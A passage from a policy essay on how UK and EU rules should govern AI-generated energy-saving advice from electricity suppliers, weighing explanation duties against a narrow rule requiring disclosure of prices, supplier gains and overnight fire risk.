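These rules mainly protect people from misleading claims about benefits. An authority in the EU can require a company to produce evidence for a claimed saving, but the rules give the company no general duty to explain how its software selected the recommendation, so it could lawfully send an accurate figure without any reason. Leaving out information that customers need can also be misleading. The fire risk might qualify, but these rules don't clearly require the company to mention it, so a customer would have to rely on a broad rule about omissions.

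### How much the rules should demand

The small amounts at stake are a good argument for light rules. Even at £46 a year, the saving from running the dishwasher at a different time may be worth less than the time it takes to read a long explanation with every message. Suppliers would also pass the cost of preparing and checking the explanations on to customers. Ofgem argues that detailed rules would have to cover every eventuality, which is hard when the technology changes quickly.

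A general duty to explain would not necessarily produce useful explanations. None of AgentSwitch's ten testers mentioned the explanations it offered. A supplier could meet a badly written rule with an empty explanation, and telling customers that advice comes from AI would not help them find mistakes in it.

But the stakes are higher if the advice is wrong or the household can't safely follow it, and people who are short of money may find the advice hardest to refuse. Ofgem also warns that people excluded from digital services may be poorly represented in the data used to train AI. The advice may therefore suit them least, and they may find it hardest to challenge that advice through an app.

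Suppliers may also benefit from advice that does nothing for the customer. If a supplier pays less for electricity at night, it saves money when a single-rate customer runs an appliance at 2 a.m. instead of 7 p.m., but the customer's bill stays the same. Telling that customer "electricity is cheaper at night" would be misleading, because only the supplier pays less. Ofgem recognises that opaque AI can leave suppliers knowing much more than their customers, but it doesn't ask suppliers to disclose when they gain from their own advice.

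A narrow rule would deal with these problems better than a duty to explain everything. It could require suppliers to state the two prices behind any saving they promise, to make clear when only the supplier or the grid stands to gain, and to mention the fire risk when they advise running appliances overnight. This would fit in two or three sentences, and suppliers already have the information.

Customers still couldn't check whether the stated reason was the real one, but Ofgem could if suppliers kept the records it already recommends and showed them on request. The CJEU similarly requires companies to show disputed trade secrets to an authority. Ofgem could then test a sample of messages, including by rerunning the software on the same household's data with only the tariff changed. If the software still predicted a saving on a single-rate tariff, Ofgem would have found the mistake without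 customers having to read a formula.
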